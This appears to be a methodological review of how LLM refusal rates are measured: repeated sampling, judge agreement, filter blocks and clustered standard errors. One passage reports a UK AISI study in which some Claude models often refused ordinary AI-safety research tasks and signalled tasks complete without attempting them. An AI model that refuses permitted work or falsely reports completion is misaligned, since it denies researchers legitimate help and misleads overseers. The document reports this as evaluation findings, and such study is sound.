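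Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, used far more repeats than Larsen. The method borrows from reliability engineering, where testers run a component under heat or vibration to make rare faults appear sooner. Broadwater applies stress by raising the temperature or slightly changing the prompt, and treats each response as a trial with some probability of failure. Broadwater treats independence between trials as an approximation and warns that shared server conditions could make the calculated uncertainty too small.

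The main test used about 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in the AIR-BENCH 2024 safety benchmark. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B first answered each prompt three times at temperature 0, to imitate an ordinary benchmark. They then answered each prompt 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. Only an earlier calibration phase with Gemma used temperature 1. In that phase, the failure rate was about 5.5% at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.

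In this study, a failure is a response that answers a harmful request, is incoherent, or avoids giving harmful help without explicitly refusing. The choice of definition considerably changes how the models compare. The table gives the failure rates at temperature 0, from 9,000 responses per model.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content only | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
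| Also responses without an explicit refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Also incoherent text | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Broadwater concludes that shallow testing can substantially understate risk. With three responses per prompt, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma had almost equal safety scores, 0.989 and 0.978. With 100 responses per prompt, their failure rates were 7.8% and 19.5%.

The number of responses can't explain most of that contrast, because more responses to the same prompts make an average more precise but don't push it in one direction. The paper scores a safe response 1, one without an explicit refusal 0.5, and anything else 0. On the 100-response data, this gives averages of 0.92 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.88 for Gemma. Chance would typically move an average of 270 responses (90 prompts, three times each) by less than two points, so the gaps of about 7 and 10 points must have another cause. The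 judge may have scored the two phases differently.

Broadwater also reports that every model had fewer failure-free prompts in the deeper test. This is bound to happen when models fail occasionally. A prompt that has a 1% chance of failing will fail at least once in 3% of sets of three samples and in 63% of sets of 100. Flip rates rise with the number of repeats for the same reason.

Temperature made little difference to the failure rates of three of the four models. The fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, failed about 8% of the time at temperature 0 and about 3% at 0.8. Most of this drop must have come from fewer incoherent responses, because incoherent text accounted for 6.1 percentage points of its failures at temperature 0 and all other failures for only 1.7. The drop therefore doesn't mean that the model refused more reliably at the higher temperature.

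The choice of prompts had a much larger effect. Gemma's failure rate at temperature 0 was about 5.5% on the calibration prompts and 19.5% on the main set, although both sets were meant to have a similar mix of categories. Repeating the calibration prompts more times would not have predicted the failure rate on the main set.

The allocation of repeats is also questionable for estimating refusal probabilities. Broadwater used 100 repeats at temperature 0 and only 20 at higher temperatures, on the grounds that failures are rarer at temperature 0. But the model makes no random draws at temperature 0, so repeats there mostly measure small numerical differences on the server. Repeats at higher temperatures reveal more about the model's own probabilities.

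It is safer to fix the number of responses per prompt in advance than to stop sampling once the estimate settles. According to Broadwater, estimates stabilise after roughly 20 to 50 responses per prompt, but the standard error keeps falling as responses are added. For a refusal probability of 0.5, it is 11 percentage points with 20 responses, 7 with 50 and 5 with 100. Stopping when the results look stable can also hide rare answers. If a model refuses a prompt 95% of the time, there is a 60% chance that the first ten responses are all refusals, and an evaluator who stops there will record a refusal rate of 100%.

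### Repeated refusals in newer commercial models

Repeated tests of recent commercial models also show that a model can refuse a prompt in some runs but not others. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) repeatedly asked models for a numerical reliability score for a pseudo-scientific statement. At temperature 0, GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 runs in one round of testing and 3 of 20 in a later round. The difference could easily be due to chance, since the exact 95% intervals for the refusal probability are 12% to 54% and 3% to 38%. Its successor, GPT-5.2 Chat, never refused in 20 runs, which is still consistent with a refusal probability of up to 14%.

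The same study shows that a refusal probability can depend on how users reach the model. Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs through its web interface, but through the API the same version gave a score of 25 every time. More runs through only one of the two would not have revealed this difference.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (August 2026) provides a larger set of repeats. Nine models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received 60 questions asking for a negative opinion about a kind of institution, such as which advertising agency is most complacent. The study ran this direct version twice, and each model gave ten responses to each question in each run. Between the two runs, the share of questions answered changed by less than half a percentage point for five of the nine models. The largest change was 2.1 points, from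 29.3% to 27.2%, for Claude Opus 5. Averages over 600 responses were therefore quite steady, even for models that sometimes answered and sometimes refused.

At the provider's default settings, 23.3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's response pairs within the same question and condition were byte-identical, compared with less than 0.7% for all the other models except GPT-5 mini. The study interprets this as nearly deterministic sampling. Identical responses can be consistent with the coin-toss model, since independent samples will often match when one short reply is highly probable. They would violate it if the provider returned a stored response instead of generating a new one. An evaluator can look for this by checking whether the duplicates come mainly from requests sent close together.

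The same study tested how stable refusals are on existing benchmarks. It sent 7,664 prompts from ten public collections to six models, once per model. It then sent each refused prompt, except those in the most harmful group, four more times to the model that had refused it. This covered 4,518 model-prompt pairs. About 9% of these pairs got mixed verdicts across the four repeats, with a range of 1.9% to 15.0% across models.

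Most of these refusals were therefore steady over four repeats, but the true share of prompts with mixed behaviour must be higher than measured, because a prompt with a refusal probability of 0.95 has only a 19% chance of being answered at least once in four responses. The figures also exclude prompts that the model happened to answer on the first pass, and responses on which the two judges disagreed. They can't be compared directly with Larsen's flip rates, which come from a different selection of prompts and a different number of repeats.

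The models answered the mixed prompts 42.3% of the time in the four responses used to select those prompts, but only 23.1% of the time when the study sent the prompts once more. Stricter scoring of disagreements between the judges probably explains part of the drop. Selection explains another part, because a prompt that the model answers 5% of the time can enter the mixed group only if at least one of its four responses is an answer, which makes its apparent answer rate at least 25%.

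## Deciding which responses count as refusals

When *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* retried the prompts that GPT-5.6 Sol had refused, 1.9% of them got mixed verdicts. That figure ranges from 1.1% to 29.1% under other defensible rules for handling responses on which the two judges disagreed, even though the model's behaviour is the same. A refusal rate or flip rate therefore means little without the rule used to turn responses into verdicts.

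### Between a plain refusal and a full answer

The table below sorts 1,000 invented responses to a 200-prompt benchmark with five repeats per prompt. In each row, the last column gives the refusal rate if the evaluator counts the responses in that row and every row above it as refusals.

| Response | Example for the shed prompt | Number | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit refusal | The model says it can't help with opening locks | 90 | 9% |
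| Redirection | The model only suggests calling a locksmith | 50 | 14% |
| Provider block | A filter stops the request | 30 | 17% |
| Partial answer | The model suggests bolt cutters but won't explain how to spare the door | 60 | 23% |
| Clarifying question | The model asks what kind of padlock it is | 20 | 25% |
| Empty output | The model uses up its tokens on reasoning | 10 | 26% |
| Incoherent text | The response breaks down into word fragments | 10 | 27% |
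| Full answer | The model explains how to remove the padlock | 730 | |

Most rubrics count redirection as refusal, so they need a rule for distinguishing it from answering. Under the door-in-the-face study's rubric, doing the same task in a different way is compliance, while offering a different task is refusal. For example, giving marketing tips to a user who asked for a fake review is a refusal. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) similarly counts a disclaimer followed by the requested content as compliance, but counts a response as a refusal if it offers only phrases like "it's important to note that..." and no substance.

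The judge also needs a rule for requests with false premises. If a user asks what ratio of lemon juice cures cancer and the model replies that none does, the door-in-the-face rubric counts the response as compliance because the user received correct information. If the user asked for an article promoting the cure and got the same correction, it counts as a refusal because the model didn't write the article. Under this rubric, the judge also ignores whether the model was right to refuse.

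Empty and incoherent responses are usually technical failures, which can occur when the model's reasoning uses up the token limit. The door-in-the-face study found that this could happen with limits below 1,024 tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 2,048 for GPT-5 mini. It therefore treated a response as a failed call if it hit the limit with fewer than 400 visible characters. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compares refusals in English and Somali, gives empty, off-topic or garbled output a separate label, "unclear".

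Larsen has no label for garbled responses, so they must be classified as refusals, partial answers or compliance. He found the lowest compliance rate, 3.0%, at temperature 1, and suggests that less coherent output may explain it. If so, part of the apparent safety gain at that temperature comes from lower-quality responses.

Evaluators who label ambiguous responses separately must still decide whether to include them in the denominator. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* includes them, but counts them neither as compliance with harmful requests nor as refusals of benign ones. A model that often produces ambiguous text will therefore look good on both measures, unless the evaluator also reports how many responses were ambiguous.

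### Where partial answers go

*SomaliBench Eval* counts a partial answer to a harmful request as compliance, while Larsen classifies it separately. This choice changes the measured gap between two models in Larsen's data. Qwen3 8B refused 92.5% of the time and gave partial answers 6.5% of the time, compared with 78.5% and 14.4% for Gemma 3 12B. The gap in refusal rates is 14 percentage points if only full refusals count, but about 6 points (99.0% versus 92.9%) if partial answers also count as refusals.

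Larsen also checked how the rule affects his flip rate, using the same 20 responses per prompt.

| Labels | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Refusal, partial answer, compliance | 24.9% |
| Partial answers count as compliance | 17.8% |
| Partial answers count as refusals | 11.4% |

Merging two labels can only remove flips, and the size of each decline shows which labels the prompts flipped between. If a prompt stops flipping when partial answers are counted as refusals, it must have received only refusals and partial answers. This was the case for 13.5% of prompts (24.9 − 11.4). By the same reasoning, 7.1% received only partial and full answers. That leaves 4.3% of prompts that received at least one full refusal and at least one full answer. Larsen correctly concludes that substantial instability remains under either two-label rule, but most of the prompts in his 24.9% figure flipped only between neighbouring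 labels.

A partial answer to a harmful prompt may already contain the dangerous part, so counting it as a refusal can hide a failure. If the prompt is harmless, a partial answer may or may not give the user what they needed. The safest approach is to label partial answers separately and calculate the refusal rate twice, once counting them as refusals and once counting them as answers.

### Refusals that the model did not write

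The door-in-the-face study used the stop reasons and error codes returned by the API to distinguish three layers at which a request can fail. A provider's filter can stop the request before or during generation, the model can write a refusal, or an output filter can withhold the finished response.

Whether filter blocks count as refusals matters a great deal for Claude Opus 5. In August 2026, it received the 1,319 prompts of OR-Bench-Hard, the harder part of a benchmark of harmless requests that sound harmful. The filter blocked 17.4% of them, and the model refused a further 6.2% in writing, so blocks made up 73.7% of the combined refusal rate of 23.6%. Opus 5 had the lowest refusal rate of the six models in the study when only written refusals were counted, but the third-highest, behind Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, when blocks were included.

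Neither figure measures how often Opus 5 would refuse without the filter. That rate would be 6.2% if the model answered every blocked prompt and 23.6% if it refused them all. Leaving the blocked prompts out of the denominator gives 7.5%, which is probably too low because the filter probably removes the prompts that the model was most likely to refuse. Blocks should count as refusals in a claim about what customers experience. A claim about the model's training should be based on written refusals, with the share of blocked prompts reported beside them.

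In a supplementary test by Weidener and colleagues, the vast majority of refusals from Anthropic's models were also filter blocks, which never reached the judges.

### Matching phrases

The cheapest judge is a program that searches for phrases such as "I can't help with". It always gives the same verdict on the same response, but models differ in how they phrase refusals. On the door-in-the-face study's 7,664 screening prompts, phrase matching put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, while the judge models put it at 20.9%, because GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. Phrase matching undercounted refusals for Opus 5, at 7.0% compared with the judges' 11.5%, because Opus 5 tends to refuse conversationally. These errors made GPT-5 mini's refusal rate almost five times that of Opus 5, when it was less than twice as high according to the judges.

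*Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) found a phrase filter more accurate on its own data. A person read the 67 responses that the filter had flagged in one dataset and confirmed 63 as refusals. All 54 responses that began with a refusal phrase were refusals, but four of the 13 with the phrase further on were substantive answers. The check covered only flagged responses, so it can't show how many refusals the filter missed.

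### How much two judges agree

Larsen had two models, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, label the same 35,005 responses from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

| Llama's label | Claude: refusal | Claude: partial | Claude: compliance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 27,933 | 1,580 | 940 | 30,453 |
| Partial | 197 | 1,842 | 558 | 2,597 |
| Compliance | 6 | 532 | 1,417 | 1,955 |
| Total | 28,136 | 3,954 | 2,915 | 35,005 |

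They gave the same label to 89.1% of the responses. This sounds like strong agreement, but since both judges labelled most responses as refusals, they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*)/(1 − *pₑ*).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The term *pₑ* is the agreement we would expect if the judges assigned their labels at random but in the same proportions as before. The chance that both choose "refusal" would then be 30,453/35,005 × 28,136/35,005, or about 0.70. Adding the same products for the other two labels gives *pₑ* = 0.712, so κ = (0.891 − 0.712)/(1 − 0.712) = 0.62, which means the judges achieved 62% of the possible improvement over chance.

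Kappa depends on how common each label is, so it should be reported alongside raw agreement. In one part of the door-in-the-face study, two judges agreed on 86.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's responses, with a kappa of 0.21, and another pair agreed on 88.3% of Opus 5's, with a kappa of 0.69. One label was so common among Sol's 36 responses that high agreement was likely by chance.

Neither measure shows whether one judge labels more responses as refusals than the other. In Larsen's table, Llama labelled 87.0% of responses as refusals and Claude labelled 80.4%. In 2,520 cases only Llama labelled the response a refusal, and in 203 only Claude did. Random errors by judges applying the same standard wouldn't produce such a lopsided split. In 940 cases Llama labelled the response a refusal and Claude labelled it full compliance, while the reverse happened six times.

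The judges may disagree partly because the prompt template names the three labels without defining them. The program that reads the verdicts also takes the first label word it finds, so "The assistant does not refuse" would count as a refusal. Larsen acknowledges that human labels would strengthen his conclusions, and without them we can't tell which judge is more accurate. If partial answers count as refusals, the rates rise to 94.4% and 91.7%. The refusal rate for the same responses therefore ranges from 80.4% to 94.4%, depending on the judge and the rule for partial answers.

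Larsen argues from the agreement between judges that his findings on instability don't depend on the choice of judge. His data support this for whether flips occur, but less so for how often. For Llama 3.1 8B, the flip rate was 32% with the Llama judge and 27.3% with Claude. When he kept only the responses on which the judges agreed, the flip rate for the two tested models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. He rightly warns that this fall doesn't measure judge error alone, since the filter also removes responses that really were borderline.

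### When the same response gets different verdicts

Larsen's byte-identical responses also show how often a judge gives different verdicts on the same text. Across all temperatures, Claude's verdicts differed for 0.44% of the pairs of identical responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 3.61% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B. He ran the Claude judge at the API's default temperature of 1, which probably contributed to these differences.

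Random disagreement of this size hardly affects an average. Even at 3.61%, it would add a standard error of at most about 1 percentage point to the refusal rate from a single pass over 200 prompts. More responses would reduce this error but not the 6.6-point difference between Larsen's two judges. However, identical responses may be unusually easy to judge, so the random error could be larger on other responses.

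It is certainly larger for borderline cases. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) tested the common assumption that a judge at temperature 0 always gives the same verdict. The test used aisev, an open-source safety-evaluation tool that Japan's AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) released in September 2025, and the assumption failed on two levels.

The first was that aisev called the judge without setting a temperature or random seed, so the provider silently applied its default temperature of 1. Verdicts on items near the boundary between pass and fail then changed across identical runs, with disagreement of up to about 50% over 20 runs on a single item.

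The second was that some verdicts still changed at temperature 0. Verdicts on one or two of seven borderline items varied even when Tamba restricted the judge to its single most probable token. The experiment used 690 API calls to models from two providers. Because the seven items were borderline, we can't use the result to estimate how many verdicts would change in an ordinary benchmark. Evaluators can't apply even this partial remedy to judges whose temperature can't be set, which according to Tamba include Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

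*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) also found that safety judges changed their votes between runs at temperature 0 when choosing the safer of two responses. It suggests that a changed vote may mean the responses are about equally safe, and recommends repeating the judgment and averaging. Averaging reduces random variation, but it doesn't correct errors caused by artifacts, superficial features of a response that shouldn't affect its safety score. The study's main finding is that safety judges are not robust to these artifacts.

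How much scores vary randomly between repeated runs depends on the judge model. When Gupta and colleagues had several judges score each of 50 Bloom transcripts five times, the scores from Claude models, particularly Sonnet 4, almost never changed. GPT-5's scores varied much more, especially for reasoning unfaithfulness and self-preservation, and switching off its extended reasoning increased the variation. The researchers added something unique to every call to prevent the provider from reusing cached prompts, which could have caused a small part of the variation.

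A judge can be consistent without being accurate, so Gupta and colleagues also scored 40 transcripts by hand. The Spearman correlation with the human scores, which measures how similarly two sets of scores rank the transcripts, was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures may overstate the two models' accuracy, because the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying the models' mistakes.

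A rank correlation also does not detect constant bias. If a judge scored every transcript two points too high, the correlation would be unchanged, but every transcript that deserved a 5 or 6 would pass Bloom's threshold of 7. Gupta and colleagues partly address this by comparing low, middle and high scores separately. They found that Opus 4.1 agreed most with the human scores at the two extremes, which is reassuring for clear refusals and clear answers, but less so for the partial answers that cause most disputes.

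*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) shows how averaging can hide random variation. Its judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The typical standard deviation of a response's five scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1, yet the correlation between the average scores and the intended level of sycophancy stayed at about 0.88. A high correlation was easier to get because the test used only three widely separated levels.

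### Refusals in longer conversations

In a conversation with several turns, a model may refuse at first and help later, so the evaluator also has to decide which part of the conversation counts. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) faced this problem at the UK AI Security Institute. Their *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* used simulated tasks at an AI company to test whether models would sabotage safety research. They found no sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to help. Claude Opus 4.1 refused much less often, and GPT-5 rarely or never did.

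The purpose of the research had the largest effect on refusal rates. The two models refused safety-related tasks, such as reducing a model's tendency to preserve itself, much more often than general ones, such as improving its performance in math. Telling them that the research would change their own model rather than another made no difference to the overall rate. Souly and colleagues plot the refusal rates as bars without giving percentages or numbers of conversations, so readers can't calculate standard errors for these comparisons.

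The model that ran the conversations could return to an earlier point and try another approach, and often did after a refusal, so one test could have several branches. The researchers count an outcome in three ways: on the last branch only, on any branch, or as the share of branches on which it occurs. If the tested model refuses on two branches and helps on the third, the refusal score is 0, 1 or 2/3, respectively.

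These measures can differ widely. Suppose a model refuses on each branch with probability 0.3, and the evaluator starts a new branch after each refusal, up to three in total. The refusal rate is 30% if a refusal on any branch counts, about 17% if the branches are averaged within each test and then across tests, and 2.7% if only the last branch counts. The last-branch rate is so low because the evaluator stops once the model helps, so the last branch is a refusal only when all three are. The average also underestimates the 0.3 because each test stops the first time the model helps. Dividing total refusals by total branches across all tests would recover the 30%.

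*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) counts refusals differently on two cybersecurity benchmarks. On Cybench, an attempt counts as a refusal only if it failed and either its final message matched a refusal phrase or its log contained a filter block. On BOTS v1, any matching message or block is enough, so an attempt can count as a refusal and still earn points. A difference between the two refusal rates could therefore come entirely from the counting rules.

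Models that work on their own can also decline without writing a refusal. Souly and colleagues gave models a tool to signal that a task was complete, and found that Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview often used it without attempting the task. Phrase matching would miss these cases. When the models were sent automated reminders to continue, some began the task after two or three, so the refusal rate also depends on how many reminders the test allows.

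### A procedure for judging

The evaluator should write the rubric before seeing the main results, with a label and at least one example for each kind of response in the table at the start of this section. The labels should be detailed, because the evaluator can merge them later but can't split broad ones without judging every response again. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* tested its judge and written criteria on a pilot of 100 responses before the full run, and read the judge's reasons for each verdict.

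A pilot can also expose a faulty judge. In the supplementary test by Weidener and colleagues, one judge labelled 58.1% of responses "non-responsive", including long technical answers. Two other judges used that label for 17.3% and 10.5%. The original rule counted non-responsive output as a refusal and settled ties in favour of the more restrictive label, so the fault could have caused answers to be counted as refusals. The researchers removed the label from their definition of refusal for that test.

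Next, the evaluator should draw a random sample of perhaps 100 saved responses and judge each one five times with identical instructions. The share of pairs of verdicts on the same response that disagree measures the judge's random error. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) uses percent agreement and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two verdicts per response. Tamba recommends reporting the judge's disagreement alongside the scores. If the disagreement is high, the evaluator can average several verdicts per response or choose a steadier judge.

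People should then label a sample without seeing the judge's verdicts or the name of the tested model. In the door-in-the-face study, one author did this for 100 responses, mostly chosen because they were hard to judge. The two judge models agreed on 89 of them, and their shared verdict matched the human label on 81. In seven of the eight mismatches, the judges had labelled a response as declined that the human considered compliance. This suggests a constant bias, which more verdicts from the same judges would probably repeat.

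Human labels also make it possible to correct the refusal rate, provided that they cover responses the judge labelled as answers as well as those it labelled as refusals. Suppose the judge reports a refusal rate of 14%. A person reads 100 random responses from each group, confirms 90 of the refusals and finds two missed refusals among the answers. The corrected rate is

0.14 × 0.90 + 0.86 × 0.02 = 14.3%.

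The two kinds of error nearly cancel, but the corrected rate is uncertain. With two missed refusals in a sample of 100, the 95% interval for their share runs from 0.2% to 7.0%. That range alone allows a corrected rate from about 13% to 19%. Extra human labels are therefore most useful among the responses that the judge called answers, because that group is much larger.

The judge may give no verdict on some responses. In *SomaliBench Eval*, the judge's safety filter rejected 34 of 800 cases, and a native speaker labelled them by hand. Dropping these cases would have excluded them because of their content, and their refusal rate may well differ from the average.

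Using the same judge for every model helps a comparison only if the judge's bias is the same for all of them. A judge that counts opening apologies as refusals will overstate the refusal rate of a model that apologises before answering, but not that of a model that answers directly. The human-labelled sample should therefore include enough responses from each model to check the judge's errors on each one separately.

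## Calculating the error of a refusal rate

The judge's verdict on each response counts as 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else, and the refusal rate is the average. The usual standard error for an average of *n* ones and zeros is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is now the overall refusal rate. For a rate of 30% over 1,000 responses, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points.

This formula assumes that responses are independent, but responses on a synthetic benchmark aren't. Two responses to the shed prompt tend to get the same verdict, and responses to two variants of the lock seed do too, though to a lesser extent. The true error can be smaller than 1.4 points or several times larger, depending on what the refusal rate is meant to describe.

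### Four sources of variation

Suppose an evaluator uses the same *S* seeds in all *G* generation runs, each run produces *V* variants per seed, and the tested model answers each variant *R* times. Each verdict is then the long-run refusal rate plus four deviations:

verdict = long-run rate + seed + run + variant + repeat.

The seed deviation is positive for requests that the model tends to refuse however the generator phrases them. The run deviation is a shift shared by every prompt in a generation run. The variant deviation comes from the wording of one prompt. The repeat deviation is the difference between a single verdict and the prompt's refusal probability, and it includes any random error by the judge.

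Each kind of deviation has a variance, the square of its standard deviation. Averaging *n* independent deviations divides their variance by *n*, and the variances of independent quantities add up. The benchmark contains *S* seed deviations, *G* run deviations, *GSV* variant deviations and *GSVR* repeat deviations, so the variance of the refusal rate is

σ²_seed/*S* + σ²_run/*G* + σ²_variant/(*GSV*) + σ²_repeat/(*GSVR*).

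The standard error is the square root of the variance of the estimated refusal rate. Adding more runs shrinks only the last term of that variance. It doesn't shrink the seed term, because every run uses the same seeds.

The terms to include in the error depend on the claim. A claim about a frozen benchmark needs only the repeat term. A claim about everything the generator could write from these seeds also needs the variant and run terms, and a claim about harmless requests in general needs the seed term as well.

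### A worked case

An invented benchmark has one generation run, 50 seeds, four variants per seed and five repeats per variant, which makes 200 prompts and 1,000 responses. The refusal rate is 30%. The variance is 0.09 between seeds, 0.05 between variants of the same seed and 0.07 between repeats of the same prompt. These add up to 0.21, which is the variance of a single verdict (0.3 × 0.7). The table leaves out any shift between generation runs.

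| What a new measurement would change | Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Responses only | √(0.07/1,000) | 0.8 points |
| Variants and responses | √(0.05/200 + 0.07/1,000) | 1.8 points |
| Seeds, variants and responses | √(0.09/50 + 0.05/200 + 0.07/1,000) | 4.6 points |
| (All 1,000 responses treated as independent) | √(0.21/1,000) | 1.4 points |

The figure of 1.4 points is wrong for all three claims. It is too large for the frozen benchmark because it counts differences between prompts as error, even though the prompts are fixed. For harmless requests in general, it is less than a third of the correct value. The 95% interval for that claim is about 21% to 39%, but treating the responses as independent would give 27% to 33%.

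Now suppose the refusal rate also varies between generation runs, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The run variance is 0.02² = 0.0004, more than the variant and repeat terms combined (0.00032). The standard error for a new run on the same seeds rises from 1.8 points to √(0.00032 + 0.0004), or 2.7 points. Data from a single run can't reveal this variation, because a run's shift affects all 200 prompts alike.

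### When the formula holds

The seeds have to be independent draws from the kind of request the claim is about. If an evaluator thinks of locks and then adds safes, car doors and bicycle chains, the list contains less information than the same number of independent seeds would. The other draws must be independent too. Runs must not see each other's prompts, variants must come from separate calls to the generator, and each repeat needs its own conversation and random seed.

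The formula also leaves out a seed-by-run term. Suppose the lock seed produces prompts about a garden shed in one run and about a bicycle chained up at a station in the next, while the wasps' nest prompts hardly change. Any resulting rise in refusals is specific to the lock seed in that run, not shared by all the seeds. Such deviations add σ²_seed×run/(*GS*) to the variance.

With only one run, this variation is counted as part of the seed variance, because you can't tell from the data whether the model always tends to refuse a request or this run happened to make it suspicious. The 4.6-point error for new seeds is still correct, but the 1.8-point error for rerunning the generator on the same seeds is too small. If 0.02 of the 0.09 seed variance belongs to the seed-by-run term, a new run adds a variance of 0.02/50 = 0.0004, which raises the error from 1.8 points to 2.7, even if the average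 shift between runs is zero.

### The choice of judge

A judge that labels responses as refusals more readily than other judges raises the measured refusal rate, and adding prompts doesn't average out this bias. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measures how much the choice of judge affects safety verdicts. Three judge models rated 141 responses from four tested models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, to 36 prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark.

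Overall differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and their disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Differences between responses within a hazard category contributed 20.8%, and variation between repeats of the same judgment contributed less than 0.5%. In this application and another on political ideology, standard errors that ignored these sources were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

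These percentages apply to one design. With ten times as many responses, the judges' share would be larger, because only the other sources would average out. Three judges are few for estimating how much judges differ, although the judge-related share stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing left out any one of them. The statistical model also has no term for dependence among the responses, up to four, that share a prompt, which is the kind of dependence the seed term handles here.

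The study is not evidence that wording doesn't matter. Its figure of less than 0.5% for prompt wording by itself covers the judge's instructions, not the test prompts. Another 12.4% came from rewordings of those instructions that affected the three judges differently. The study also measured safety rather than refusal, and dropped three refusals from the data.

If a refusal rate is meant to hold for any reasonable judge, the evaluator can add a judge term to the formula. If judges typically differ from their average by 3 points, using one judge adds 0.0009 to the variance. In the worked case, the standard error rises from 1.8 points to 3.5 for new variants and from 4.6 to 5.5 for new seeds.

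### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

A shorter calculation of the 4.6 points uses the intraclass correlation, ρ, and doesn't require all the variances. This is the share of the total variance that lies between groups, and it equals the correlation between two members of the same group. In the worked case, two responses to different variants of a seed share only the seed deviation, so their correlation is 0.09/0.21 = 0.43. Two responses to the same prompt also share the variant deviation, so their correlation is 0.14/0.21 = 0.67.

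If every group has *m* members, the variance of the average is the value for independent observations multiplied by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

This factor is called the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* traces it to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling.

Each seed in the worked case has 20 responses. Each response shares its prompt with four others and only its seed with the remaining 15, so the average correlation is (4 × 0.67 + 15 × 0.43)/19 = 0.48. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.48 = 10.1. For a claim about requests in general, the 1,000 responses provide as much information as 99 independent ones. Multiplying 1.45 points by √10.1 gives an error of 4.6 points.

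The value of ρ depends on what counts as an observation. If the evaluator first averages the five repeats of each prompt, each seed has four observations, ρ is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.05 + 0.07/5) = 0.58, and the design effect is 2.75. The standard error is still 4.6 points, because having a fifth as many observations offsets the smaller design effect. Evaluators can therefore use an intraclass correlation from another study only if they know what that study counted as an observation.

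Measured design effects are often large. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when models name particular people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and found an intraclass correlation of 0.258. This gave a design effect of 5.90, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to about 407 independent ones. At temperature 0, repeats add almost no information. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, treating 6,750 runs on 225 short scenarios as independent would make the standard errors about 5.5 times too small. If the 30 runs per scenario were identical, the factor would be √30, which is nearly the same.

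As *m* grows, the number of independent observations a group is equivalent to approaches 1/ρ. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), a language model's repeated ratings of an item had correlations from 0.50 to 0.93 on one benchmark. Ten ratings were therefore equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings, and even a thousand would be equivalent to at most two.

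The closest test of the formula for variants of a common source comes from *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026), which used templates that each produce many versions of one school mathematics problem. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true score only 54% of the time. Multiplying the interval's width by the square root of the design effect, with ρ = 0.74 estimated from other questions, raised this to 93%.

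The formula was less accurate at predicting how much larger the standard deviation would be, giving a factor of 2.8 when the measured factor was 3.5. Qiu traced the gap to the comparison design, which drew 100 templates from a limited pool and so used a large share of it. Accounting for this raised the predicted factor to 3.49.

A similar correction applies to a refusal benchmark whose seeds come from a finite list. If the 50 seeds are a random sample from a list of 80, and the claim is about those 80, the evaluator multiplies the seed term by 1 − 50/80, which lowers the standard error in the worked case from 4.6 points to 3.2. But Qiu's results come from correctness scores for one small model, and Qiu warns that ρ is specific to a combination of model and benchmark. An intraclass correlation for one model's refusals may not apply to another's.

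### Standard errors clustered by seed

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought clustered standard errors from the social sciences to language model evaluations. The method lets observations within a group be correlated to any degree and requires only that the groups themselves are independent. With equally many responses per seed, the evaluator averages all the verdicts for each seed and treats those averages as the data. If *ȳₛ* is the average for seed *s* and *ȳ* the overall refusal rate, then

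standard error = √(Σ(*ȳₛ* − *ȳ*)²/(*S*(*S* − 1))).

In the worked case, the seed averages have a variance of about 0.09 + 0.05/4 + 0.07/20 = 0.106, so the standard error with 50 seeds is √(0.106/50), or 4.6 points. The three parts don't need separate estimates, because the spread of the seed averages already includes them. Miller's general formula also works for groups of unequal size. It divides by *S*² rather than *S*(*S* − 1), which makes the standard error 1% smaller with 50 seeds and 11% smaller with five.

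Clustering by seed doesn't account for a shift between runs, which moves all the seed averages together. With several runs, the evaluator can average each seed's results over the runs, calculate the clustered error, and add σ²_run/*G* to its square.

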